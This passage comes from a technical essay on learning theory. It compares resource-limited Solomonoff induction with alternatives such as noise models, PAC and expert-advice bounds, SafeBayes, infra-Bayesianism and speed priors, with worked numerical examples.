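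Lattimore and colleagues construct a warning signal that does not require knowing the source. It measures how far the hypotheses disagree with the mixture, weighted by their current credence. With probability at least 1 − delta, the error at every moment is at most this disagreement divided by the product of delta and the true source's prior weight. For ten equally weighted hypotheses and a delta of 1%, this means multiplying the disagreement by 1,000. For a 120-bit program and the same delta, the factor is about 10^38, so the bound would almost never be low enough to be reassuring. The guarantee also fails if the time limit has removed the source.

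### When the rule behind the data is fast

A time bound on the rule that produces the data can also strengthen a guarantee. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider sequences in which only some bits follow a rule. Their example is a stream of films, each followed by a bit recording whether it is in colour. The rule for this bit is simple, but a probability distribution over realistic films would be extremely complicated. Solomonoff's bound includes the complexity of both, so it doesn't help someone who cares only about the colour bits.

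They prove a bound that depends on the labelling rule alone. Let f be a function that a k-bit program computes, and suppose this program always finishes within a fixed computable time bound, which may depend on k and the length of the input. The inputs can be any strings at all. Let e_i be the probability that M gives to the wrong value of the ith label, after rescaling its probabilities for the two values to sum to one. Then for any fixed exponent gamma greater than 1,

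sum over all i of e_i^gamma ≤ constant · k^(1+gamma) · (log k)^(2·gamma).

The constant depends on the time bound. For squared errors, gamma is 2, and the bound grows roughly as k^3 times a power of log k.

For general patterns, where a k-bit program with no time bound decides which continuations are allowed, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound on squared errors is of order k^4 · 4^k. Doubling k from 20 to 40 multiplies the first bound by about 18 and this one by about 18 trillion. The first theorem also covers a narrower kind of pattern, so the time bound doesn't account for the whole difference. They don't know whether a polynomial bound holds for general patterns.

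In the proof, the time bound makes it possible to list all the candidate classifiers of up to k bits, since any program that runs too long can be given a default answer. At each input, the remaining candidates vote on the label. There are at most about 2^k candidates to begin with, and at least half of those remaining are eliminated whenever the majority is wrong, so the majority can be wrong only about k times. The proof builds a predictor based on these votes and uses the fact that M dominates it.

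This theorem gives M a better guarantee when the rule happens to be fast, whether or not anyone knows that it is. M still has no time limit and remains uncomputable, so the theorem doesn't show that discarding slow programs improves predictions.

The condition that gamma exceeds 1 is necessary. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the plain sum of the errors can grow without limit, even for a classifier that always answers 0. For suitable inputs and infinitely many N, the first N errors add up to at least a constant times log N/(log log N)^2. The sum can grow without limit even if the errors tend to zero.

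Bushnaq's version of the problem avoids this difficulty because his programs receive the inputs and predict only the labels. A program therefore cannot gain weight by predicting the films well. If a k-bit classifier meets the time limit, the mixture's total log loss on the labels is at most k bits, whatever the inputs. The plain sum of the mixture's error probabilities is then at most k · ln 2, or about 14 for a 20-bit classifier. Bauwens and Kuznetsov likewise note that the sum stays bounded if an "online" form of algorithmic probability replaces M. For classification, a time-limited mixture that takes the inputs as given can therefore have a stronger guarantee than M, as long as the mixture's class includes the classifier.

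## When no program fits the data exactly

The guarantee relative to the best program assumes that each program outputs probabilities. If each program instead prints one fixed sequence, as in the original definition of M, a single wrong bit permanently reduces its weight to zero. A program that predicts 999,999 bits correctly and misses the next one then has the same weight as a program that was wrong from the start.

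Requiring an exact fit can eliminate every program under a length limit. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of at most 100 bits, and each prints at most one 150-bit string. If a fair coin is tossed 150 times, all 2^150 strings are equally likely, so the chance that any program fits the record is below 2^101/2^150 = 2^-49, or about one in 560 trillion. If no program is left, the predicted probability of heads is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

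A little noise has the same effect on a simple pattern. Suppose a source alternates between 0 and 1, but a faulty sensor flips one bit in a thousand at random. The program that repeats 01 fails at the first flip. A longer program can still fit the data by storing the positions of the flips, which takes about 11 bits per flip. If the repeating program takes 30 bits, a program limited to 100 bits can store about six flips, so after about 7,000 bits of data, probably no program within the limit will fit.

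*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* concludes that for anyone with a lot of data, finding even one program that reproduces all of it is too hard. According to the essay, people get around this by ignoring most of their data and accepting models that get some of the past wrong.

### Overfitting as a shortage of resources

Unlimited Solomonoff induction always has programs that fit the data exactly, because a long enough program can store any record of coin tosses. About as many of these programs store heads as tails for the next toss, so the predicted probability of heads stays close to one half.

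A length limit can upset this balance even while some programs still fit the data. Suppose the limit is 160 bits and the code for printing stored bits takes 10. After 150 tosses, a program that has stored them all has no room for another, so it prints whatever its code produces when the stored bits run out, say a 0. If programs like this hold most of the remaining weight, the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to a 0 on the next toss of a fair coin.

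This is an example of overfitting, which means learning accidental details of past data in a way that makes future predictions worse. The essay calls it odd that a simple model known to be wrong can predict better than a complicated one that has got everything right so far. It attributes this to data mixing what we want to model with things we want to ignore. A commenter added that full Solomonoff induction does not overfit, because it has unlimited resources and can learn every property of the data. A limited predictor that uses its resources on irrelevant properties has less left for the relevant ones.

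Allowing programs to make some errors keeps the class from becoming empty but does not prevent overfitting. Suppose we pick the program that agrees with the 150 tosses most often. If the outputs of 2^101 programs are as varied as random strings, the best of them will match about 140 tosses, but it will still be wrong about half the time on the next 150. We therefore need a way to estimate how much of a program's fit is due to luck.

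### Programs with a noise model

One solution is to let programs output probabilities. We can turn any deterministic program into a probabilistic one by adding a noise rate. With a rate of 0.001, the program that repeats 01 assigns a probability of 0.999 to the bit it predicts and 0.001 to the other bit. The log loss is about 0.0014 bits for each correct bit and about 10 bits for each flipped one. Over a million bits with 1,000 flips, the total loss is about 11,400 bits.

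A deterministic program would need extra bits to store the flips, about as many as the noise model adds in log loss. The noise model doesn't store the flips, so its program stays short enough for the class.

The essay suggests using Bayes' theorem to combine a program's complexity with how well it fits the data, given the noise. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so a bit is worth adding only if it reduces log loss by more than one bit. Storing the position of one flip among a million bits takes about 20 bits and saves about 10, so the mixture gives more weight to treating the flip as noise. If the sensor also failed at every 5,000th bit, a rule for those failures might take 30 bits and would save about 2,000.

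The guarantee bounds log loss relative to the best program and holds for any source. But the noise model assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. Such assumptions are common in statistics. For example, a commenter on the essay pointed out that ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising large coefficients, finds the most probable coefficients if the noise and the prior are both Gaussian.

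### The best fit to independent samples

We can also drop the noise model and count errors. Suppose each program reads an input and answers 0 or 1, and we choose the program with the fewest errors on a sample of inputs with known answers. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning gives conditions under which this choice will also do well on new inputs. The "agnostic" version does not assume that any program is always right.

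The argument has two steps. For a single program and m independent samples, the chance that its observed error rate differs from its true error rate by more than r is at most 2·exp(−2mr²). If we add up these chances for all N programs and want the total to be at most delta, we need

r = √(ln(2N/delta) / 2m).

With N = 2^101, m = 100,000 and delta = 1%, r is about 0.019, so with 99% confidence every program's observed error rate is within 0.019 of its true rate. The observed rates may understate the chosen program's error by up to 0.019 and overstate the best program's by the same amount, so the chosen program's true error rate is within about 0.04 of the best in the class.

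With only 150 samples, the same calculation gives a margin of about 1.0, which guarantees nothing, so a program that matches 140 of 150 coin tosses is not evidence of a pattern.

*Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) uses a related result, the Occam's razor bound, which gives each program its own margin. If a program of L bits has prior weight 2^-L, the margin for 100,000 samples at 99% confidence is about 0.010 for a 20-bit program and 0.019 for a 100-bit one. Choosing the program with the lowest sum of observed error and margin therefore limits overfitting even when the class is infinite.

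These bounds assume that the samples are independent and that new inputs come from the same distribution. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* acknowledges that this differs from predicting a time series, but still prefers this approach to seeking a guarantee of finding the one true answer. For example, a program chosen for its success on summer weather may fail in winter without violating the bound, because winter days are not samples from the same distribution.

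### Prediction with expert advice

Prediction with expert advice needs no assumption about the source of the data. It treats each program as an expert that makes a guess in every round and compares the predictor's mistakes with those of the best expert in hindsight.

A standard method starts by giving all N programs equal weight. In each round, the predictor picks a program at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies its guess. It then multiplies the weight of every program that was wrong by e^-s, where s is a fixed positive number. If the best program makes m* mistakes in T rounds, the predictor's expected number of mistakes is at most

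m* + (ln N)/s + sT/8.

The second term accounts for the extra mistakes from starting without knowing which program is best, and the third for those from reacting to each round's result. The total is smallest when s = √(8·ln N/T), which makes the regret at most √(T·ln N/2). For 2^101 programs and 100,000 rounds, s is about 0.075 and the regret is at most about 1,870 mistakes. If the best program is wrong 20,000 times, the predictor's expected number of mistakes is at most about 21,870.

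The predictor has to choose at random. If it were deterministic, a source that could compute its guesses in advance could make all 100,000 of them wrong, while the better of "always 0" and "always 1" would be wrong at most 50,000 times. With random choices, the guarantee holds even if the source's output depends on the predictor's earlier guesses, as long as it doesn't depend on the next draw.

The class can be infinite. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) shows that a learner can achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, on any class that is a countable union of classes learnable in this online setting. The set of all programs qualifies because we can list the programs one by one.

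### Why low log loss does not ensure few mistakes

A Bayesian mixture has a bound on log loss that holds for any source. When some program in the class is always right, this bound also limits the number of mistakes, because each mistake adds at least one bit of log loss, so the mixture needs no separate method for limiting them.

If even the best program makes errors, the same argument gives a much weaker guarantee. A program with an error rate of u and a matching noise rate loses H(u) bits per round on average, where H(u) = −u·log2(u) − (1−u)·log2(1−u). Grünwald and Langford prove that the mixture's long-run mistake rate is at most H(u). This bound is about 8% for u = 1% and about 72% for u = 20%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

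One of their examples shows how log loss and the number of mistakes can diverge. In each round, one of three programs, picked at random, gives the right answer, and the other two both give the result of a single coin flip. Each program is wrong one time in three, and its log loss with the best noise rate is about 0.92 bits per round.

Suppose a blend gives each program's answer a weight of one third. Half the time, all three programs are right and the blend loses nothing. The other half, two programs give the same wrong answer, so the blend gives the right answer a probability of 1/3 and loses about 1.58 bits. Its average loss is 0.79 bits, which is lower than any single program's, but its most probable answer is wrong half the time, while each program is wrong a third of the time. Adding all blends to the class to fix the misspecification would therefore encourage a Bayesian to settle on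 a predictor that makes more mistakes.

#### A Bayesian that never finds the best classifier

Grünwald and Langford's main theorem shows that a Bayesian learner can keep making too many mistakes however much data it gets. They consider an infinite list of classifiers, which are rules that output 0 or 1 for each example. To apply Bayes' rule, they give each classifier an unknown noise rate that is the same for all examples.

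In one version of their construction, 40% of examples are hard, and every classifier guesses at random on them. On the easy examples, one good classifier is always right. The others all agree with each other on these examples and are wrong one time in twelve. The good classifier therefore has an error rate of 20%, compared with 25% for each of the others.

With so many bad classifiers, some will by luck have been right on every hard example so far. After m examples, about 0.4m have been hard, so we expect to find one such classifier among the first 2^(0.4m). Under the priors they consider, which fall only a little faster than 1/k along the list, its low prior weight amounts to a penalty of about 0.4 bits per example. But its observed error rate is only 5%, so its log loss is lower than the good classifier's by H(0.2) − H(0.05), or about 0.44 bits per example. This exceeds the penalty, so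 in the long run the lucky classifier becomes overwhelmingly more probable than the good one.

A classifier that has fit the data by luck is wrong 25% of the time on new examples. As it starts to fail, another lucky classifier takes its place. The probability that the full Bayesian predictor is wrong at least 25% of the time therefore approaches one as the data grow. For a predictor that uses only the most probable classifier, a similar construction can raise the error rate to almost 36%.

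The Occam's razor method avoids this failure with the same prior and the same data. A prior penalty of 0.4 bits per example adds about 0.37 to the lucky classifier's observed error rate, which is only 0.15 lower than the good classifier's. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method's error rate converges to the best in the class.

They agree that this exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice. To defend their way of turning classifiers into probabilities, they asked three Bayesians how they would do it, and all three proposed the same method. Solomonoff-style weights meet the theorem's requirement because describing the kth classifier on a computable list takes only slightly more than log2 k bits.

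A class with limits on both length and running time is finite, so the failure must eventually end. Their analysis implies that, for a finite class of n classifiers, the Bayesian can do worse than the Occam's razor method until there are about log2 n examples. For 2^101 programs, that is about the first 100 examples.

#### The same failure in ordinary regression

Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar failure in a more familiar setting in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; revised version in *Bayesian Analysis*, 2017). The task is to predict a number Y from a number X using polynomials whose degree must also be learned. The model assumes that the noise has the same variance for every X.

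In their simplest experiment, a fair coin determines how each data point is generated. If it lands heads, X is random between −1 and 1 and Y is noise around zero. If it lands tails, X and Y are exactly zero. The best prediction is always Y = 0, which is the simplest polynomial in the class, has substantial prior weight, and fits half the data exactly.

These easy points cause the failure because they violate the assumption of constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured ever more complex polynomials, which predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the data so that the noise was constant, standard Bayesian inference did very well. With a single large model instead of a choice among many, Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model. The evidence for this failure comes from simulations, whereas Grünwald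 and Langford have a proof.

*Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) explains how bad predictions can have a good log loss. The Bayesian blend of many polynomials has a very small variance at X = 0, so it gains a lot on the easy points there. Its curve is wrong elsewhere, but it loses less on those points than it gains at X = 0. At about 90 data points, the blend's log loss was far below that of the best single hypothesis. If the model and prior were correct, the probability of a gap that large would be less than e^-30. In one experiment, the blend's average squared error up to 100 data points was about three times the best achievable.

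### Updating more slowly than Bayes' rule

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less influence. They raise the likelihood, the probability a hypothesis gives to the data, to a power eta, called the learning rate:

new weight is proportional to prior weight · likelihood^eta.

Setting eta to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 prevents any learning. With eta = 1/2, evidence that would multiply the odds by 16 under Bayes' rule multiplies them by only 4.

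In the classification example, setting eta = 1/2 reduces the lucky classifier's advantage from 0.44 to 0.22 bits per example. Its prior penalty is still 0.4 bits per example, so the good classifier stays ahead.

The right learning rate depends on the unknown source, so Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses the rate from the data. For each candidate eta, it goes through the data in order and, at each step, calculates the average log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current weights. It then picks the eta with the lowest total loss. Scoring single hypotheses removes the advantage of blending. In the example with three programs, the blend loses 0.79 bits per round, but a randomly drawn program loses at least 0.92, so a low score requires putting most of the weight on hypotheses that are good individually.

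In the polynomial experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Across the experiments, it did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. Choosing the learning rate by Bayesian methods did not work, because the blending that causes the problem also improves the Bayesian score. Of the four versions of SafeBayes tested, one was uncompetitive and none of the others was clearly best. The researchers also say that more study is needed on whether standard Bayes fails this way on real data, and that someone who cares only about log loss should keep using Bayes' rule.

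*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reports similar failures for methods that choose the hypothesis with the shortest combined description of hypothesis and data. Even with finitely many models, such a method may choose very bad ones at fairly large sample sizes before it settles on the best. Later work suggests that a lower learning rate also helps these methods.

The expert-advice method also updates slowly. With a noise rate of 20%, whenever one program is right and another is wrong, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the right one by 4. The expert-advice method with s = 0.075 multiplies them by only 1.08, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.05. This slow updating weakens the guarantee when some program is perfect. A majority vote that discards every program after its first mistake would then make at most 101 mistakes, while the bound for the expert-advice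 method is about 1,870.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

All these methods still use programs that predict every observation. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses hypotheses that may leave some observations unpredicted. One such hypothesis, called a law, might be that every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Noise in the odd-numbered bits cannot refute this law, no matter how long the record is.

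A law of this kind corresponds to a set of probability distributions instead of just one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) requires the set to be closed and convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members, and defines a reward's expected value as the lowest that any distribution in the set gives. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the older idea of representing beliefs by such sets to Isaac Levi and Peter Walley's work on imprecise probability.

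Suppose an agent gets one point for each bit it guesses correctly. Under the law about even bits, it can get every even bit right and guess the odd bits at random, for a worst-case expected score of 0.75 per bit. An agent with low regret for every law in its class will, in the long run, score at least about as well as the best worst-case value among the true laws. The class does not have to contain the true source, only a useful law about it. That value is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out in a comparison with another form of online learning.

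For sequence prediction, the ordinary Solomonoff prior M can already do some of this. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a 2011 result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which implies that M learns to predict the even bits when no computable rule generates the odd ones. But the proof is hard, and according to the essay, it is unknown whether M also succeeds when the even bits are only usually 1. The essay describes this as unsatisfactory for something people find obvious.

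The advantage is clearer for an agent that acts. Suppose a source prints 1 at every position not divisible by a square number above 1 (positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and so on) and 0 at the rest. No finite-state machine can produce this sequence. An agent with low regret for every finite-state hypothesis may still act absurdly after seeing a long stretch of it, because that stretch is extremely improbable under all the agent's hypotheses.

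A simple law captures much of the square-free pattern by requiring a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaving the rest free. Suppose the agent loses one point for every 1 and another for every absurd action. Under this law, an adversary can print 1 at up to two thirds of positions, so an agent that never acts absurdly loses at most two thirds of a point per step on average. The square-free pattern has a 1 at only about 61% of positions, but an agent that acted absurdly on it would lose about 1.61 points per step. An agent that minimizes its worst-case loss under this law therefore cannot act absurdly on that pattern.

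The essay nevertheless calls the guarantees that researchers can currently prove "pretty weak". Its main example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things happen that none of the agent's laws explain, it can touch the stove and still do better than its worst case. Similarly, an agent that happens to guess 90% of the odd bits correctly could get 40% of the even ones wrong and still score the guaranteed 0.75.

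One proposed fix is to add laws that limit the average loss from everything the agent does not model. The essay objects that such a law must specify the period over which loss is averaged. If the period is fixed, a long enough run of bad luck can refute the law, however long the period. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the agent might have to spend half its life testing the law.

In the comments, a defender of the theory replied that an agent might touch the stove to explore, as chemists do when they try something that looks foolish. The essay's author answered that this agent had already explored and knew the result. The defender accepted that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis favoured doing so. The defender then proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to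 the best robust policy for the true law, but soon withdrew it because two laws can both be true of the same world, and there may be no single policy best for both.

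## Penalising slow programs instead of excluding them

The methods in the previous section keep the time limit and relax the requirement that a program fit the data exactly. Another approach replaces the limit with a penalty, so that a program gets less weight in the mixture the longer it runs but is never excluded just for being slow. This also removes the need to choose a limit. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a prior of this kind in *The Speed Prior*.

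### Schmidhuber's prior and a simpler variant

Schmidhuber based his prior on an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of L bits, for L up to i, for 2^(i−L) steps. Each new phase doubles the time that every program gets, and a program one bit longer gets half as much. For example, an 8-bit program that needs 500 steps gets 256 steps in phase 16 and 512 in phase 17, so it first succeeds in phase 17. The prior combines the results of all phases:

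S(x) = sum over phases i of 2^-i · (sum of 2^-L over the programs that print x in phase i).

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show that a program of L bits that prints x in t steps contributes 2^-2L/t to this sum, up to a constant factor. The program first succeeds around phase L + log2 t, which has a weight of about 2^-L/t. That weight is multiplied by the program's term in the inner sum, 2^-L.

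Program length therefore counts twice. This is easier to see in *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes the same prior as the output of a coin-flipping procedure. A machine starts with a limit of one step. When it reaches the limit, it tosses a coin, doubles the limit on heads and stops on tails. When it needs a new program bit, it tosses a coin to choose the bit and halves the limit. To run an L-bit program for t steps, the machine needs L tosses to give the right bits, and about L + log2 t heads to offset the halvings and allow t steps.

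Filan and colleagues also propose a variant that charges for length only once:

S(x) = sum of 2^-L/t over all programs that print x, where t is the program's running time.

Doubling a program's running time now carries the same penalty as adding one bit to its length. Leonid Levin's time-sensitive measure of complexity, Kt, is the minimum of L + log2 t over programs.

Here are the four programs from the earlier example, with each one's share of the total weight under M and under both speed priors:

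| Program | Next bit | M | Variant | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits, 1,000,000,000 steps | 1 | 69.6% | 0.0001% | 0.0006% |
| 8 bits, 500 steps | 0 | 17.4% | 52.6% | 80% |
| 9 bits, 900 steps | 1 | 8.7% | 14.6% | 10% |
| 10 bits, 200 steps | 0 | 4.3% | 32.8% | 10% |
| Probability of a 1 | | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The variant lowers the probability of a 1 from 0.78 to about 0.15. This is also lower than the 2/7 that results from a limit of 1,000 steps, because the variant penalises the 9-bit program for being slower than the two fast programs. The 6-bit program has almost no influence but remains in the mixture. If the next bit is a 1 and the 9-bit program then predicts a later bit wrongly, the 6-bit program determines the predictions from there, whereas a limit of 1,000 steps would leave no program at all.

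Changing the machine also has less effect under this variant. In the earlier example of two machines, the change slowed a program from 900 steps to about 8,800, which put it over the limit. Under the variant, that slowdown divides the program's weight by about ten, as would adding 3.3 bits to its length.

### The two defining properties

Filan and colleagues identify two properties that justify calling something a speed prior, and they know of no other distributions that have both.

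The strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined prior probability of at most 1/t for the variant, or a constant times 1/t for Schmidhuber's prior. This total counts a string only if all its shorter beginnings can be printed in time, since otherwise it would count the same programs repeatedly. The bound for the variant holds because any program that prints such a string takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^-L/t. The values of 2^-L for these programs sum to at most one, so the weights sum to at most 1/t.

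The same reasoning limits how much a predictor can miss by stopping early. When Ben's computer stopped the 6-bit program after 1,000 steps, the Solomonoff probability of a 1 could still be anything from 0.09 to 0.78. More computing time would not narrow this range until the program printed something. Under the variant, a 6-bit program that is still running after 1,000 steps can contribute at most 2^-6/1,000, so the probability of a 1 is between 0.07 and 0.58. If the program is still running after a million steps, the range shrinks to between 0.145 and 0.147, which is narrow enough for Ben to stop.

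The other property is that if some program prints the first n bits of the sequence in f(n) steps, and g(n) grows faster than f(n), then the share of the weight held by programs that take more than g(n) steps tends to zero. For example, the two primality tests take about n²/2 and (2/3)·n^1.5 steps to print n bits. If the faster test is ten bits longer, the slower one starts with 1,024 times the weight, before the penalty for time. Under the variant, the slower test keeps its lead until about bit 1.9 million, where its time penalty offsets its advantage in length, and its share then shrinks gradually. Under a hard limit of 1,000n steps, it was excluded at bit 2,001.

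Schmidhuber's prior counts the ten extra bits twice, so the short, slow program keeps its lead until about bit two trillion. The theorem describes what happens eventually, but with realistic amounts of data a program like this can still have most of the weight.

### Errors on a fixed sequence

Suppose a program of L bits prints the true sequence and takes t(n) steps to print the first n bits. By dominance, the variant gives those bits a probability of at least 2^-L/t(n), which bounds its total log loss:

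−log2 S(x) ≤ L + log2 t(n).

For Schmidhuber's prior, the bound is 2L + log2 t(n), plus a constant. M's bound is L, with no term for time. For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, and ignoring constants, the same conversion from log loss to errors as before gives these bounds on the number of errors:

| Bits of data | M | Variant | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 139 | 166 | 305 |
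| 1,000,000 | 139 | 194 | 332 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 139 | 249 | 388 |

Counting at least one bit of log loss per error gives tighter bounds of 100, about 140 and about 240 errors for a million bits. Either way, M's bound stays constant and the other two grow with log n. The growing bounds are weaker guarantees because they allow errors to continue for ever, but the errors become very rare, since each doubling of the data adds fewer than three to the bound.

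The guarantee also covers programs that a hard limit would remove. If the 6-bit program is the true source and needs a billion steps for every bit, it takes 10^15 steps to print a million bits. The base-2 logarithm of 10^15 is about 50, so the variant's total log loss is at most about 56 bits. Under a limit of 1,000 steps per bit, the mixture has no such guarantee unless a program within the limit computes the same sequence.

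Extremely slow programs keep some weight, but the guarantee for them is weak or worthless. A program that takes 2^(n/10) steps adds n/10 bits to the bound, which allows one bit of loss for every ten symbols, however much data there is. One that takes 2^n steps adds a full bit per symbol, and random guessing does as well. The bound on the loss per symbol approaches zero only if the logarithm of the running time, log2 t(n), grows more slowly than n.

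Some of the loss in these bounds may not come from wrong predictions. A program's weight under the variant falls as it prints more bits, even if every bit is right. If a program takes n² steps to print n bits and accounts for all the weight, its weight after bit 1,001 is (1,000/1,001)² of its weight after bit 1,000, or about 99.8%. The predictor assigns the missing 0.2% to neither 0 nor 1 as the next bit. Over n bits, these gaps add up to exactly the 2·log2 n bits in the bound, even though the predictor never makes a mistake. With many competing programs, it is harder to tell how much of the logarithmic term comes from wrong predictions. Filan and colleagues leave open whether their bounds can be improved.

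### Random sources

For random sources, Filan and colleagues prove a guarantee for the variant only. They assume that some program can estimate the source in polynomial time, meaning that it computes a number at least a fixed fraction of mu(x) for every string x, and that these numbers themselves form a semimeasure. If E is the expected loss of a predictor that knows mu, the variant's expected loss exceeds E by at most

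2D + 2√(E·D),

where D is the relative entropy from the source to the variant and grows no faster than a constant times log n. The formula is the same one that earlier gave M at most about 8,500 extra errors in a million flips of a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads. If time adds 2·log2 n bits to the coin's 100-bit description, the figure for the variant is about 10,000.

The proof requires fast programs for the strings that a random source is likely to produce. It uses a decoder that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each string x, with width equal to the string's probability mu(x). The decoder reads its input as a binary fraction and prints the string whose segment contains it. Identifying the segment for x takes about −log2 mu(x) bits, plus at most two, and decoding takes polynomial time on average. The variant therefore gives x a probability of at least mu(x) divided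 by a polynomial, and the logarithm of that polynomial makes D grow with log n.

The same argument fails for Schmidhuber's prior because the prior penalises the input's length twice. The input that identifies x contributes about mu(x)², again divided by a polynomial. For n flips of a fair coin, mu(x) is 2^-n and its square is 2^-2n. The bound on the excess log loss is therefore about n bits, or one bit per flip, which is too weak to guarantee anything.

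A weak bound does not prove that the predictions are bad. For a fair coin, squaring might give heads and tails a probability of about 1/4 each, and rescaling would restore the correct 1/2. But if the chance of heads is 3/4, squaring gives 9/16 for heads and 1/16 for tails, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. This rough calculation suggests that predictions from Schmidhuber's prior would still correctly favour heads but would be overconfident, so someone relying on them would accept bad bets. Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee for random sources fails for his prior, but they have not proved it.

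### The time needed to compute the priors

Both priors are computable to any fixed relative accuracy, such as 1%. Filan and colleagues do this by running the phases of FAST until the programs still unaccounted for can no longer matter. The times for a string of n bits are:

| Prior | Any string | Sequence computable in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's | exponential | polynomial |
| Variant | doubly exponential | exponential |

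These are upper bounds on the time needed. Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on every sequence, for the reason in the next section, but the known upper and lower bounds are far apart.

The variant needs more computation because long programs can be fast. After k phases of FAST, the later phases can add at most 2^-k to Schmidhuber's prior. Since that prior gives every n-bit string a probability of roughly 2^-2n or more, about 2n phases are enough. For n = 20, that is 40 phases and about 10^14 steps. Under the variant, programs longer than k bits can together contribute as much as 1/(k+1), because reading such a program may take only k+1 steps. The remainder therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and the algorithm needs more than 2^n phases to get it below 2^-n. For n = 20, that is over a million phases, each of which doubles the time given to every program.

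If some program computes the sequence in polynomial time, the string seen so far has a much higher probability, so the algorithm can stop sooner. It can decide when to stop by comparing the weight it has already found with the most that could remain, which requires no advance information that the sequence is easy. To predict, however, it must also evaluate the bit that the true program does not print. A program can print that bit by running the true program for n bits and then writing the other symbol. This program has to store n, which raises the exponent of n in the running time by four under Schmidhuber's prior.

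Although the number of steps is polynomial, it also includes a constant factor of about 2^200, or 10^60, for a 100-bit program. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) takes a more practical approach, using a speed prior with a fixed program length that a finite computation can evaluate. According to the paper, nothing guarantees convergence to the full prior. This approach reintroduces a hard limit, but as an approximation to the prior rather than part of its definition.

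### Limits fixed in advance

Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, had already shown that a predictor can run in polynomial time if the sources it predicts must meet limits fixed in advance. As Filan and colleagues describe his result, a source meets the limits if a program can compute the probability of any n-bit string within gamma(n) steps while reading at most alpha(n) bits of its own code. If alpha is logarithmic, gamma is polynomial and both are computable in polynomial time, one polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every such source.

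The logarithm keeps the number of programs manageable. If alpha(n) is 2·log2 n, a program can read about 20 bits of its code when n is 1,000, so there are about a million cases to try. With gamma(n) = n², each case takes up to a million steps, so the total is about 10^12 steps, and it grows as n^4. But a source that takes n³ steps does not qualify, and neither does one whose program needs 100 bits from the start. Adding 100 to alpha would admit the second source but multiply the work by 2^100.

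Filan and colleagues regard this arbitrary choice of limits as the main disadvantage of Vovk's approach. Their variant covers every polynomial at once, but they have no polynomial-time method for computing it. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) contains a result similar to Vovk's for betting. For any polynomial t(n), some strategy computable in about t(n)·n·log n steps always has at least a fixed fraction of the money that each t(n)-step strategy would have, though the fraction depends on which strategy it is compared with.

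There appear to be no published improvements to the 2016 bounds, and few people have followed up the work by Filan and colleagues; the Australian National University's record of the paper lists six citations. The closest recent result, in *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), draws samples instead of computing the prior. The learner sees inputs one at a time and predicts a label for each. An unknown process generates the inputs within a known polynomial time limit, and the correct labels follow a fixed rule from a known class. The learner samples from a universal distribution over processes that meet the limit. This is easy because it only requires running random programs, but sampling continuations of the inputs already seen is hard if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

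Voitovych and colleagues prove that the learner's share of mistakes approaches zero at a rate that depends on the time-bounded complexity of the input process. Convergence can be extremely slow. One term in their bound is D·T/log2(1 + N/T), where T is the number of rounds, N the number of samples and D the relative entropy from the true process to the sampled one. If T is a million, N a trillion and D 100, this term is about five million mistakes, ignoring constants. That is more than the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing for a run of that length. Like Vovk's learner, theirs needs a time limit chosen in advance, so the result does not replace the speed priors' guarantees.

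### A belief about the world or a convenience

Schmidhuber intended the speed prior as a belief about where data come from. He assumes that a machine generates them deterministically and thinks it plausible that its resources are limited. He therefore postulates that the total probability of data that take more than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he describes this as "translating resource limitations into a priori probabilities".

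The phrase resembles the principle in *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, but that principle restates the reasoner's shortage of time, whereas Schmidhuber's postulate concerns the source's. Ana and Ben can accept the postulate whatever computers they own, and getting a faster computer gives neither of them a reason to change the prior. If they have grounds for the postulate, penalising slow programs is a Bayesian restriction, unlike the time limit, although it lowers the weights of hypotheses instead of removing them.

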